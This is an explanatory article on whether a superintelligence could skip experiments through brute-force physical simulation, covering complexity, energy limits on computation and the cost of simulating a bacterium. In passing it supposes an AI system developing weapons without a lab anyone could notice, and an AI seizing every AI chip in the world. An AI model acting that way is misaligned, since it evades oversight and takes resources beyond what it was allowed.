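# Can a superintelligence replace experiments with brute-force physical simulation?

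## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

Physical simulation means computing what a physical system will do from a model of its parts and the laws they obey. Engineers simulate the airflow over a wing before they build it, and forecasters simulate the atmosphere, which they can't experiment on. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far such simulation could replace experiments. Some think a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, could simulate the physical world well enough to skip most laboratory work. Others answer that the calculations are too large for any computer, or that nobody has the measurements needed to start them.

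In drug discovery, for example, chemists make candidate molecules, test them on proteins, cells and animals, and then give those that pass to volunteers and patients. Most candidates fail. But a drug and the patient who takes it are both made of atoms, and atoms follow laws that physicists can write down. Could a machine compute the drug's effects so that no one has to test it? If so, years of trials would shrink to computing time, and an AI system could develop medicines or weapons without a laboratory that anyone might notice.

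### Four tasks in one question

The drug question combines four tasks that need different resources. The narrowest is simulating one known system. Suppose a chemist knows the structure of a molecule, of the protein it should block, and of the water around both. Finding out whether the molecule sticks to the protein then takes no further data, only computation.

In practice the chemist rarely has just one molecule in mind, and usually has to search for the best among candidates that may number in the trillions. Without a shortcut, the search takes the computing time of one simulation multiplied by the number of candidates. A machine could simulate any single molecule perfectly and still fail at the search, because it would never get through the list.

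Sometimes the rule is unknown and has to be inferred from observations, as Einstein inferred general relativity. Drug researchers usually know the physical laws involved, but they often don't know a higher-level rule, such as which protein drives a disease. Inferring an unknown rule takes evidence that distinguishes between rival hypotheses, and people disagree about how much of it a very capable reasoner would need.

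Learning the state of a particular object is a separate task, because physical laws determine only how a state changes over time. The starting state has to come from a measurement or a record. A doctor who wants to know how one patient will respond needs facts such as that patient's gene variants, liver function and other medicines. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a military example in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. A planner who simulates an invasion of Taiwan has to know how many troops the island has and where they are, and an AI system cannot deduce that from first principles.

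Distinguishing these tasks helps in assessing arguments from games. Isaac King, a reader whose comment Lee quotes, reasoned that the world follows "a set of relatively simple deterministic rules" just as chess does, so a machine could train on simulated physics as chess programs train against themselves. But in chess all the rules are known in advance and the complete state is visible on the board, so a program only has to simulate and search, while drug developers face all four tasks.

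### The laws of everyday matter

King is right that physicists have the rules. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry were "completely known", but that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble".

The physicists Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, made the same point with the equation on the page. It is Schrödinger's equation,

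iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ,

where the wave function Ψ describes the joint state of all the electrons and nuclei in a piece of matter, ħ is a constant of nature, and H adds up the energy of their motion and of their electrical attraction and repulsion. Laughlin and Pines left out light, which is easy to add, along with gravity and nuclear reactions, and called the result, for practical purposes, the theory of everything for the everyday world. It needs very little input. According to *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026), a physics text, the theory of electrodynamics and gravity at this level depends on only a few numbers, namely the strength of the electromagnetic force and the masses of the electron and the nuclei.

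*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, by the physicist Sean Carroll (2021), gives the most careful argument that no undiscovered force is at work in a living cell. Carroll claims that what physicists call the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity, is accurate and complete for the energies, densities and temperatures that people meet in ordinary life.

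Carroll's argument relies on the fact that a modern "effective" quantum field theory comes with a specified range of energies in which it should hold. Newton's law of gravity came with no such range, so when it turned out to be slightly wrong for Mercury's orbit, astronomers had had no way of working out beforehand where it would fail. Once experimenters have tested an effective theory across its range, physicists have grounds to trust it there, even for arrangements of matter that nobody has tried. The theory could still fail for two reasons. Known particles might interact unexpectedly, but that would violate the basic principles of such theories and conflict with existing experiments. Unknown particles might also exist. Carroll answers this with crossing symmetry, a principle that links how strongly a particle would affect ordinary matter to how readily collisions of ordinary particles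 would produce it. A particle with a noticeable effect on chemistry should therefore have been found already. Anything still undiscovered must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter in daily life.

Carroll considers this a good reason for belief but does not claim it is a proof. He also says that knowing the particles helps little with psychology or economics, and that dark matter remains unexplained.

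*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions an assumption behind brute-force simulation, that the facts about small things fix the facts about large ones. The argument is that people form this belief by handling everyday objects, and it may not hold at the far smaller scales that quantum field theory describes. If it doesn't, a perfect simulation of the parts could still miss something about the whole. This doubt is weaker for drugs or alloys than for fundamental physics. Chemists start from electrons and nuclei, and Laughlin and Pines note that accurate solutions for isolated atoms and small molecules agree with experiment in minute detail.

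So a drug company runs an experiment because it cannot do the calculation or lacks data about the particular cells and patients, and almost never to look for new physics. Laughlin and Pines thought the calculation would never be possible. They wrote that the equation cannot be solved accurately for more than about ten particles, and that "no computer existing, or that will ever exist, can break this barrier".

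The limit comes so early because the wave function has a number for every joint arrangement of the electrons. In a small box with ten grid points along each of its three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. Two electrons therefore take a million numbers, and ten take 10³⁰. This limit applies to solutions without simplification. Chemists treat far larger molecules every day with approximate methods, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over how good those methods can become.

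### How cost grows

The state space of a system or design is the set of all configurations it could have. Suppose a drug molecule has a fixed core with ten sites, and a chemist can attach any of twenty chemical groups to each site. The state space then contains 20¹⁰ molecules, or about ten trillion. With twenty sites, it would contain about 10²⁶.

Brute force means testing every candidate in such a space or, for a single system, simulating every detail without shortcuts. A machine that checked a billion molecules per second would finish the ten-site problem in under three hours, but the twenty-site problem would take it more than three billion years. Physicists avoid brute force wherever they can. *Quantum field theories with many fields* gives the example of snooker, where they predict a game by tracking 22 balls rather than the 10²³ or so moving parts of the atomic description.

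Numerical work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places, and FLOP/s is the number a computer performs per second. A simulation of 1,000 atoms in which every atom pushes or pulls on every other has 499,500 pairs. If calculating the force between each pair takes 20 FLOP, one step forward in time takes about ten million FLOP. A machine running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could do a hundred billion such steps in a second if it could keep all its processors busy.

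With 2,000 atoms, the number of pairs rises to about two million, four times as many. Work that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size N, here N², is called polynomial. *Why Is Quantum Chemistry So Complicated?* (2023) reports that the work in quantum chemistry's standard methods grows as the cube or a higher power of the number of orbitals, the one-electron functions from which chemists build a wave function. Doubling the number of orbitals then multiplies the work by at least eight.

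Exponential cost multiplies by a fixed factor each time N goes up by one. The count of possible molecules grows in this way, by a factor of twenty per site, and so does the table of numbers for the electrons in the box, by a factor of 1,000 per electron. For small N the two kinds of growth can look alike, as a comparison of N³ with 2ᴺ shows for a machine that performs a billion steps per second:

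| N | N³ steps | Time | 2ᴺ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27,000 | 27 microseconds | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

### P, NP and the worst case

Computer scientists use the same distinction to classify problems. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, such as sorting a list. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not there is a fast way to find one. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial".) The standard example is a travelling salesman who has a list of cities and wants to know whether some round trip through all of them is shorter than, say, 1,000 kilometres. He can check a suggested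 route by adding up the distances, but to find one by brute force he may have to go through 181,440 routes for ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Most specialists expect that the two classes are not the same, but this is unproven and is the best-known open question in the field. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would yield polynomial methods for every problem in NP. Finding the salesman's shortest route is NP-hard, so most specialists don't expect a method that is both fast and exact for every map.

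The drug search fits this scheme badly in one respect, because a candidate molecule is hard to check. The salesman's difficulty is finding a route, since checking one is trivial, but a chemist needs either a demanding simulation or a trial to check a promising molecule.

People also easily forget that hardness results concern the worst case. A proof that no efficient method solves every instance of a problem doesn't show how hard any particular instance is. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the example of Quicksort, a common sorting method. Quicksort makes a few tens of millions of comparisons on a shuffled list of a million items but can need about 500 billion on the worst list of that length. Programmers use it anyway because such lists are rare. Solvers have also handled travelling-salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities, for which the number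 of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits.

Chemistry may be similar. The molecules chemists care about are a small and perhaps atypical selection from everything the equations allow. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (Chan, 2024) therefore offers a conjecture about how much computation the rule-of-thumb methods chemists use require, a question no theorem settles.

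### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, holds that a sufficiently intelligent reasoner needs very little evidence. He writes in a short story, quoted by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. This claim about inferring laws does not by itself show what a machine could simulate.

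In early 2014, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the difficulty of the interesting problems, including those in computational chemistry, grows much faster than their size. He therefore thought a sudden leap to godlike AI was unlikely. Within weeks, Hertling (2014) published a friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. He thought the relevant probabilities were too poorly known for either side to be confident.

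titotal grants that an AI system could simply look up the laws of physics and denies that this would get it far. Exact solutions are out of reach and the workable approximations make errors, even for a property as basic as the band gap of a semiconductor, so ambitious plans would still need experiments. Lee, in Understanding AI, puts the weight on data. A simulator is only as realistic as the real-world observations that went into it, and he expects AI systems to have to gather these by the same slow methods as everyone else.

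Gwern, by contrast, argues that complexity theorems about worst cases and exact answers put few limits on an agent that can settle for good approximations, change the problem or acquire more computers. Gwern also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that if P and NP differ, the limitation would apply to every classical computer and plausibly to human brains too, so it would not show that machines cannot outdo people.

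## How much more computing power physics allows

An agent that follows Gwern's advice and acquires more computers will eventually run short of energy for them. Physicists can estimate how much computing it can do before that happens, because they know the minimum energy an ordinary computer must turn into heat for each bit it erases.

### The computing advantage

The computing advantage, A, is the factor by which one agent's usable computing power exceeds another's. The agents may be people, companies, states or AI systems. Three ratios multiply to give it:

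A = (energy supply) × (operations per joule) × (work saved by better algorithms).

Suppose an AI system has a hundred times its rival's electricity, chips that do ten times as many operations per joule, and programs that reach the same answer with a fifth of the operations. Then A is 5,000.

The third ratio is the hardest to estimate, because a better algorithm often changes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Calculating the force between every pair of N atoms takes about N²/2 steps, while methods that group distant atoms together take roughly N log₂ N. Grouping reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 50 for a thousand atoms and about 25,000 for a million. A single value of A can therefore include an algorithm's gain only for a problem of a stated size, and the energy limits below fix only the first two ratios.

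Humans also use computers to run simulations, so comparing an AI system's computing power with a human brain's would greatly overstate its advantage at simulation. A chemist who wants to know whether a molecule binds to a protein rents time on a supercomputer. An AI system that thinks a million times faster than she does but rents the same machine can't run that calculation any faster unless it finds a better algorithm.

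Since rivals differ, it helps to fix one. In what follows the rival is a single exascale computer, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

### Computing power in 2026

The public rankings include five exascale supercomputers. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year, put the Chinese system LineShine first in June, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By November, all 500 machines on the list together reached 19.57 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). An agent that owned all 500 would have an A of about 20.

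Those scores come from a test in which the machine solves a large, dense system of linear equations, which keeps its processors busy. TOP500 also publishes results from HPCG, a test in which processors have to wait for data from memory, as they do in many physical simulations. LineShine reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on HPCG, one percent of its score on the first test. The definition of A therefore refers to usable computing power.

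AI companies own far more hardware than the supercomputing centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre processor, were running at the end of 2025. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so the whole stock has an A of about 16,000. But scientists usually simulate with 64-bit numbers, and Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. On that assumption, the same chips would have an A of only about 1,000 at 64 bits.

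The stock has grown since then. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the largest known AI data centres alone held the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 count.

No single agent controls all of this. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An AI system that seized every AI chip then running in the world would have had perhaps four or five times the computing power of those three companies combined.

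The stock of chips tripled during 2025, but it can't keep tripling for long without more efficient ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 16 million of them draw up to about 11 gigawatts. After seven more years of tripling at that efficiency, the chips would need more energy than humanity now uses in total. A larger advantage in computing power depends on how much less energy each calculation could use.

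### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. A box that holds a single gas molecule shows why. The molecule stores one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half of the box and 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the molecule in the left half wherever it started. The machine can remove the partition between the halves, so that the molecule moves through the whole box, and then push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains.

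One molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Slowly halving the volume at a constant temperature therefore takes work equal to

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

with the integral running from half the box to the whole. The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the beginning, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it comes to

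1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A cleverer mechanism would not remove this energy requirement. As the physicist Charles Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), the laws of motion never turn two different physical states into the same state. Erasure does this to a computer's logical states, turning both 0 and 1 into 0, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, usually as heat in the random motion of the surrounding molecules.

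The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle depends on the second law of thermodynamics and so can't provide independent support for that law. Bennett thinks this objection has merit, but it doesn't offer a way around the limit, because a computer that beat the limit would then break the second law. Critics have also described devices that seem to erase a bit without giving off heat. In the examples he examines, Bennett finds a step where two possible histories of the machine merge into one, and the machine gives off the missing heat at that step.

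*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. But *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes an experiment in which ordinary hardware did not reach the limit. The experimenters counted single electrons in silicon cells of DRAM, a common type of memory. The cells fell short even when erasure took an effectively unlimited time, because the experimenters could not start them in thermal equilibrium.

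### From energy to computing power

Humanity uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. That would be enough to erase about 7 × 10³³ bits a second at 300 kelvin. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, since about 1,360 watts of sunlight cross each square metre at the Earth's distance and a sphere of that radius has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. At the same temperature, that would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

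The number of FLOP these erasures allow depends on how many bits a processor erases per operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for one operation on 4-bit numbers. If the work grows with the square of the precision, the range becomes roughly 500 to 50,000 for 16-bit numbers and 8,000 to 800,000 for 64-bit ones. If each switch counts as one erased bit, 10⁴ erasures per FLOP is a reasonable round figure at 16 bits and an optimistic one at 64. Humanity's energy use would then allow 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s and the Sun's output about 10⁴³, which are about 10¹² and 10²⁵ times the speed of one exascale machine.

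A 10⁶-fold advantage in computing power is a useful lower benchmark because an agent could in principle reach it with existing machines. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Germany's JUPITER, the most efficient of the five exascale computers, performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 15.79 megawatts. A million copies would use about four-fifths as much energy as humanity does.

Better chips would greatly reduce the energy needed. Nearly all processors today use a transistor technology called CMOS, which Ho and colleagues estimate can reach at most about 200 times the H100's efficiency, give or take a factor of about five. Their central estimate works out to about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule for 64-bit numbers. At that efficiency, an advantage of 10⁶ would take about 54 gigawatts, or 0.3 percent of humanity's energy use.

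Under the same ceiling, conventional chips could not reach an advantage of 10¹², at least on Earth. With all of humanity's energy, they would reach about 4 × 10⁸. They fall short partly because transistors need ten to a few hundred times Landauer's energy per switch to store a bit reliably. Charging the wires between them uses still more.

| Advantage A | FLOP/s | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
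| 10⁶ | 10²⁴ | Most of humanity's energy with today's best supercomputers, or 0.3 percent of it at the estimated CMOS ceiling |
| 10¹² | 10³⁰ | All of humanity's energy, with chips at Landauer's limit |
| 10²⁵ | 10⁴³ | The Sun's whole output, with chips at Landauer's limit |

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, since its output reveals its input. An AND gate does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of the other three input pairs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that most processors discard many bits in this way on every clock cycle, up to one per gate.

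Engineers can replace the AND gate with one that keeps its inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits, so the gate erases nothing. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input, and that this need not take much more time or memory. In principle, such a machine could draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards, and Landauer's limit would not restrict it.

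Circuit designers save energy by raising and lowering voltages gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching. Slower changes waste less energy, but they also slow the computation. For circuits of this type, *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) derives that N times the energy efficiency requires switching about N times more slowly. This gain also requires devices that leak less, so that they hold their state for longer.

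A device that runs N times slower loses N times less energy per step and takes N times fewer steps per second, so it draws N² times less power. An agent with a fixed power supply can therefore run N² times as many devices, which together perform N times as many steps per second. A thousandfold gain takes a million times as much hardware, with every device running a thousand times slower. This is acceptable for testing a long list of molecules, because separate devices can test separate molecules. But a long simulation of one system slows down, because each moment has to be computed from the one before.

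Some designs might avoid the trade-off. In a ballistic computer, the moving parts coast through the calculation at a constant speed without losing energy. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) proposes a related scheme that would swap bits at gigahertz rates using less than Landauer's energy. But Bennett notes that ballistic machines must be isolated from heat and noise. Any real computer also makes errors, and it must erase a bit to correct each one.

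Reversible logic would save little energy in conventional chips. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* estimates that these chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. Those parts only carry bits, which is already a reversible operation.

### The fastest possible computer

Even a computer that gave off no heat would have a top speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured above its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least

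t = h/4E

to change into a state that a measurement can distinguish from the first with certainty. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 has to make such a change, so one joule allows at most 6 × 10³³ flips a second. Landauer's limit concerns energy that a computer loses as heat, whereas this one concerns energy that the computer holds while it works and may keep.

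*Spacetime foam* (2008) repeats the proof, which is short. A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies Eₙ and weights pₙ, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h),

and the two states are perfectly distinguishable when S is zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term shows that the real part of S is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus 2/π times the imaginary part. When S is zero both parts vanish, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t can't be less than h/4E.

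In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If the computer could use all of its mass as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ elementary logical operations a second. Dividing the energy among more gates would not raise the total, because each gate would slow down in proportion. At 10⁴ of these operations per FLOP, Lloyd's computer would have an A of about 5 × 10²⁸, some thousands of times the solar benchmark.

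Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, which gives 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics said Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem has a firmer basis and gives a figure four times as high.

Lloyd's machine is not a practical design. Its memory would look like a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Later work suggests that even the theoretical figure is optimistic. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only very restricted quantum states can reach the maximum speed. This excludes states with some probability of every possible configuration, such as those of a system in thermal equilibrium. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's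 bound by a factor of a thousand for a machine that works in parallel and a billion for one that works serially.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and computes using the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons. He estimated that it could perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which gives an A of about 10¹⁸.

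In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated an absolute limit by treating everything within the observable universe as a computer that has been running since the Big Bang. He calculated the available energy by multiplying the density of matter by c² and by the volume that light could have crossed. Dividing that energy by Planck's constant gives a rate, and multiplying the rate by the age of the universe gives a total of about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. Lloyd ignored factors of ten or so throughout. Almost all of those operations would be particles moving and colliding, so the total is an upper bound on any calculation done so far. It is also a lower bound on the work a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. Waiting would not raise the limit much. *Universal Limits on Computation* finds that if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, any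 observer can process only a finite amount of information in the future, comparable to Lloyd's total.

### Heat and memory

Removing heat becomes a problem long before a computer reaches these speeds. If Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit per operation at 300 kelvin, it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times the rate at which humanity uses energy. Lloyd calculated that the plasma version must make fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations to avoid overheating. Even then, clearing the errors would take a flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts through a one-litre box, which is about the power output of the Sun.

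A computer that ran at 300 kelvin on the Sun's whole output would have to be enormous for the same reason. In space it could lose heat only by radiation, and a surface at that temperature radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre. A shell around the Sun would need a radius of about 260 million kilometres, beyond the orbit of Mars, and a signal would take almost half an hour to cross it. Processors on opposite sides could work on separate problems but could hardly work together on one that changes quickly.

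Colder chips lose less energy per erased bit, but cooling them on Earth saves no energy overall, because the refrigerator uses at least as much as the chips save. In space, a shell at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits as one at 300 kelvin for the same power, but it would need 10,000 times the area to radiate that power.

Memory already limits ordinary machines. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, an operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Moving data also slows machines down, as LineShine's one percent on the HPCG test shows. Larger memories make the problem worse unless the connections grow with them. In an example from Lloyd, reading 10²³ bits through a channel that carries 10¹² bits a second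 would take more than 3,000 years.

A machine with an advantage of 10¹² could also run out of memory. The full quantum description of ten electrons in a small box takes 10³⁰ numbers. A computer performing 10³⁰ FLOP/s could update each number once a second, but storing them at 64 bits each would take more than 6,000 tonnes of matter, even with one bit on every atom. Storing the description of twenty electrons the same way would take more than a million times the mass of the Sun.

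## What extra computing power buys when simulating one system

An agent with a million times its rival's computing power can rarely simulate a system a million times as large. How much larger the system can be depends on how quickly the computation required grows with the system's size, and on whether all the extra processors can work at once.

### From computing power to size

Suppose that simulating a system of size N takes cNᵏ operations, where c and k are fixed numbers, and that the rival can just afford size N. An agent with a computing advantage of A can then afford a larger size N′, for which

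cN′ᵏ = A × cNᵏ, so N′ = A^(1/k) × N.

If the cost instead doubles with each unit added to N, the agent can afford a size for which

c × 2^(N′) = A × c × 2^N, so N′ = N + log₂ A.

A given increase in computing power therefore multiplies the size of the system that can be simulated if the computation needed grows polynomially with size, but adds only a fixed number of units if it grows exponentially. The table applies both formulas to an advantage of 10⁶, which existing machines could reach in principle, to 10¹², which would take all of humanity's energy at Landauer's limit, and to 10²⁵, which would take the Sun's whole output.

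| Cost grows as | A = 10⁶ | A = 10¹² | A = 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10⁶ times larger | 10¹² times larger | 10²⁵ times larger |
| N² | 1,000 times | 10⁶ times | 3 × 10¹² times |
| N³ | 100 times | 10⁴ times | 2 × 10⁸ times |
| N⁷ | 7 times | 52 times | 3,700 times |
| 2ᴺ | 20 more units | 40 more units | 83 more units |

The N⁷ row matters in chemistry because the computation required by a form of coupled-cluster theory, one of the most trusted methods for small molecules, grows at that rate. A chemist who can simulate 20 atoms with this method could simulate about 1,000 with 10¹² times the computing power. The requirements of an exact quantum description grow much faster, since describing N particles with two states each takes about 2ᴺ numbers. If the rival can handle 50 such particles, an agent with the Sun's whole energy output can handle 133.

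An algorithm that lowers the exponent can help more than any of these machines. With 10¹² times more computing power, an N⁷ method could simulate a system 52 times larger, while an equally accurate N³ method could simulate one 10,000 times larger. Any computation the N³ method saved at the original size would add to that gain.

A low exponent can also understate the work a larger simulation needs. In molecular dynamics, which treats atoms as particles that obey Newton's laws, the work per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, as in the top row of the table, because most of the force on an atom comes from its neighbours. But larger systems usually need more steps, because they take longer to do anything of interest. A molecule that drifts at random needs four times as long to cover twice the distance, and a cube twice as wide holds eight times as many atoms, so simulating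 the wider cube until molecules have drifted across it takes 32 times the work. The work therefore grows as the fifth power of the width, and an advantage of 10⁶ allows a cube only about 16 times as wide.

Turbulence is a similar case. Engineers describe a flow by its Reynolds number,

Re = (speed × size) / viscosity,

which measures how strongly the fluid's momentum outweighs its internal friction. (The viscosity here is the friction coefficient divided by the fluid's density.) At a high Reynolds number, large eddies break up into smaller ones, and these break up again until friction smooths them out. By a standard estimate from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, the smallest eddies are Re^(3/4) times smaller than the largest.

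A simulation that resolves every eddy therefore needs about Re^(3/4) grid points in each of three directions. The time steps have to shrink along with the grid, so their number also grows as Re^(3/4). The total amount of computation is the product of these four factors, so it grows as the cube of the Reynolds number.

Air flowing at 15 metres per second over a model wing 10 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 100,000. For a car on a motorway, the figure is about eight million, or 80 times as high. An engineer whose computer was just powerful enough to resolve every eddy around the wing would need about 500,000 times the computing power and about 19,000 times the memory to do the same for the car. A 10⁶-fold advantage would be enough for that step, but not for the step from the car to a storm system.

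### One bacterium, atom by atom

Living cells are a harder test, and an agent that hoped to skip laboratory work in medicine would want to simulate them. An *E. coli* bacterium has a volume of about one cubic micrometre. Water contains about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so at that density the whole cell has about 10¹¹ atoms. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) represented more than six billion atoms in and around a smaller bacterium, 400 nanometres across, and their counts imply about the same density.

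Each step in time has to be very short. The bonds between hydrogen and heavier atoms vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and a step that skipped over much of a vibration would give the wrong forces. With steps of one femtosecond, as *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024) notes, a single nanosecond takes a million of them. Chemists often hold the bonds to hydrogen at a fixed length, which lets them use two femtoseconds. *E. coli* can divide in about 20 minutes under good conditions, so one division takes

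1,200 s / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ s) = 6 × 10¹⁷ steps.

About 400 other atoms lie within a nanometre of any given atom. Counting each pair once leaves 200 pairs per atom, and at 20 FLOP per pair the work comes to 4,000 FLOP per atom per step. The total is

10¹¹ × 4,000 × 6 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10³² FLOP.

An exascale computer would need almost eight million years for this, even with all its processors busy. The estimate leaves out the weaker forces between distant atoms. It also leaves out chemical reactions, which ordinary molecular dynamics can't represent because it never breaks or forms a bond.

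On a simple count of operations, a large enough advantage would solve the problem. A million exascale machines would take about eight years, and an agent with an advantage of 10¹² over one such machine would need four minutes, less time than the cell itself takes. The number of atoms is not an obstacle. *MD Simulation of Hundred-Billion-Metal-Atom Cascade Collision on Sunway Taihulight* (2021) describes a simulation of as many atoms as the bacterium contains, though metal atoms need simpler force calculations than proteins do. It identifies memory as the main limit on size, while the duration depends on how fast the computer completes each step.

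### Why more processors stop helping

Computing an atom's next position requires the current positions of its neighbours. Thousands of processors can share the force calculations within one time step, but they can't start the next step until that one is finished. *Computational molecular engineering as an emerging technology in process engineering* (2013) concludes that large simulations are easier to manage than long ones because the evolution in time has an "inherently sequential nature".

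Even if the arithmetic took no time, the processors would have to exchange messages at every step. *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (Shim, Greskamp and colleagues, 2022) reports that a message between two nodes of an ordinary supercomputer takes about one microsecond. If each step requires sending positions out and getting forces back, it takes at least two microseconds. The bacterium's 6 × 10¹⁷ steps would then take at least 38,000 years, however many processors the agent adds.

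Shim and colleagues work at D. E. Shaw Research, a company that builds computers only for molecular dynamics. Its latest machine, Anton 3, links up to 512 chips in a three-dimensional grid. Each chip handles the atoms in one box of space and exchanges data mainly with the chips that handle neighbouring boxes. Circuits on the chip calculate the force between two atoms directly. Because atoms move little between steps, the network sends only the change in each atom's position.

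These measures cut the time for a message between neighbouring chips to 55 nanoseconds. If each pair is counted as 20 FLOP, a full Anton 3 calculates forces at the equivalent of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a small fraction of exascale speed. Shim and colleagues report that it still runs molecular dynamics more than a hundred times faster than the best general-purpose supercomputers of its day.

Communication between chips has been harder to speed up than calculation. Anton 3's chips calculate forces 24 times as fast as Anton 2's, but they exchange only about twice as much data per second, and the time per message fell by less than half. At two messages per step, simulating the bacterium would still take about 2,100 years on Anton 3's network.

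Even if a future machine completed each step in one nanosecond, the simulation would still take 19 years. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so two chips that exchanged messages in both directions during a step would have to sit within 15 centimetres of each other.

The bacterium divides in 20 minutes because its atoms all move at once and no data has to travel to a processor. To simulate this in real time, a computer would have to finish each step in two femtoseconds. Light travels 0.6 micrometres in that time, which is less than the length of the cell.

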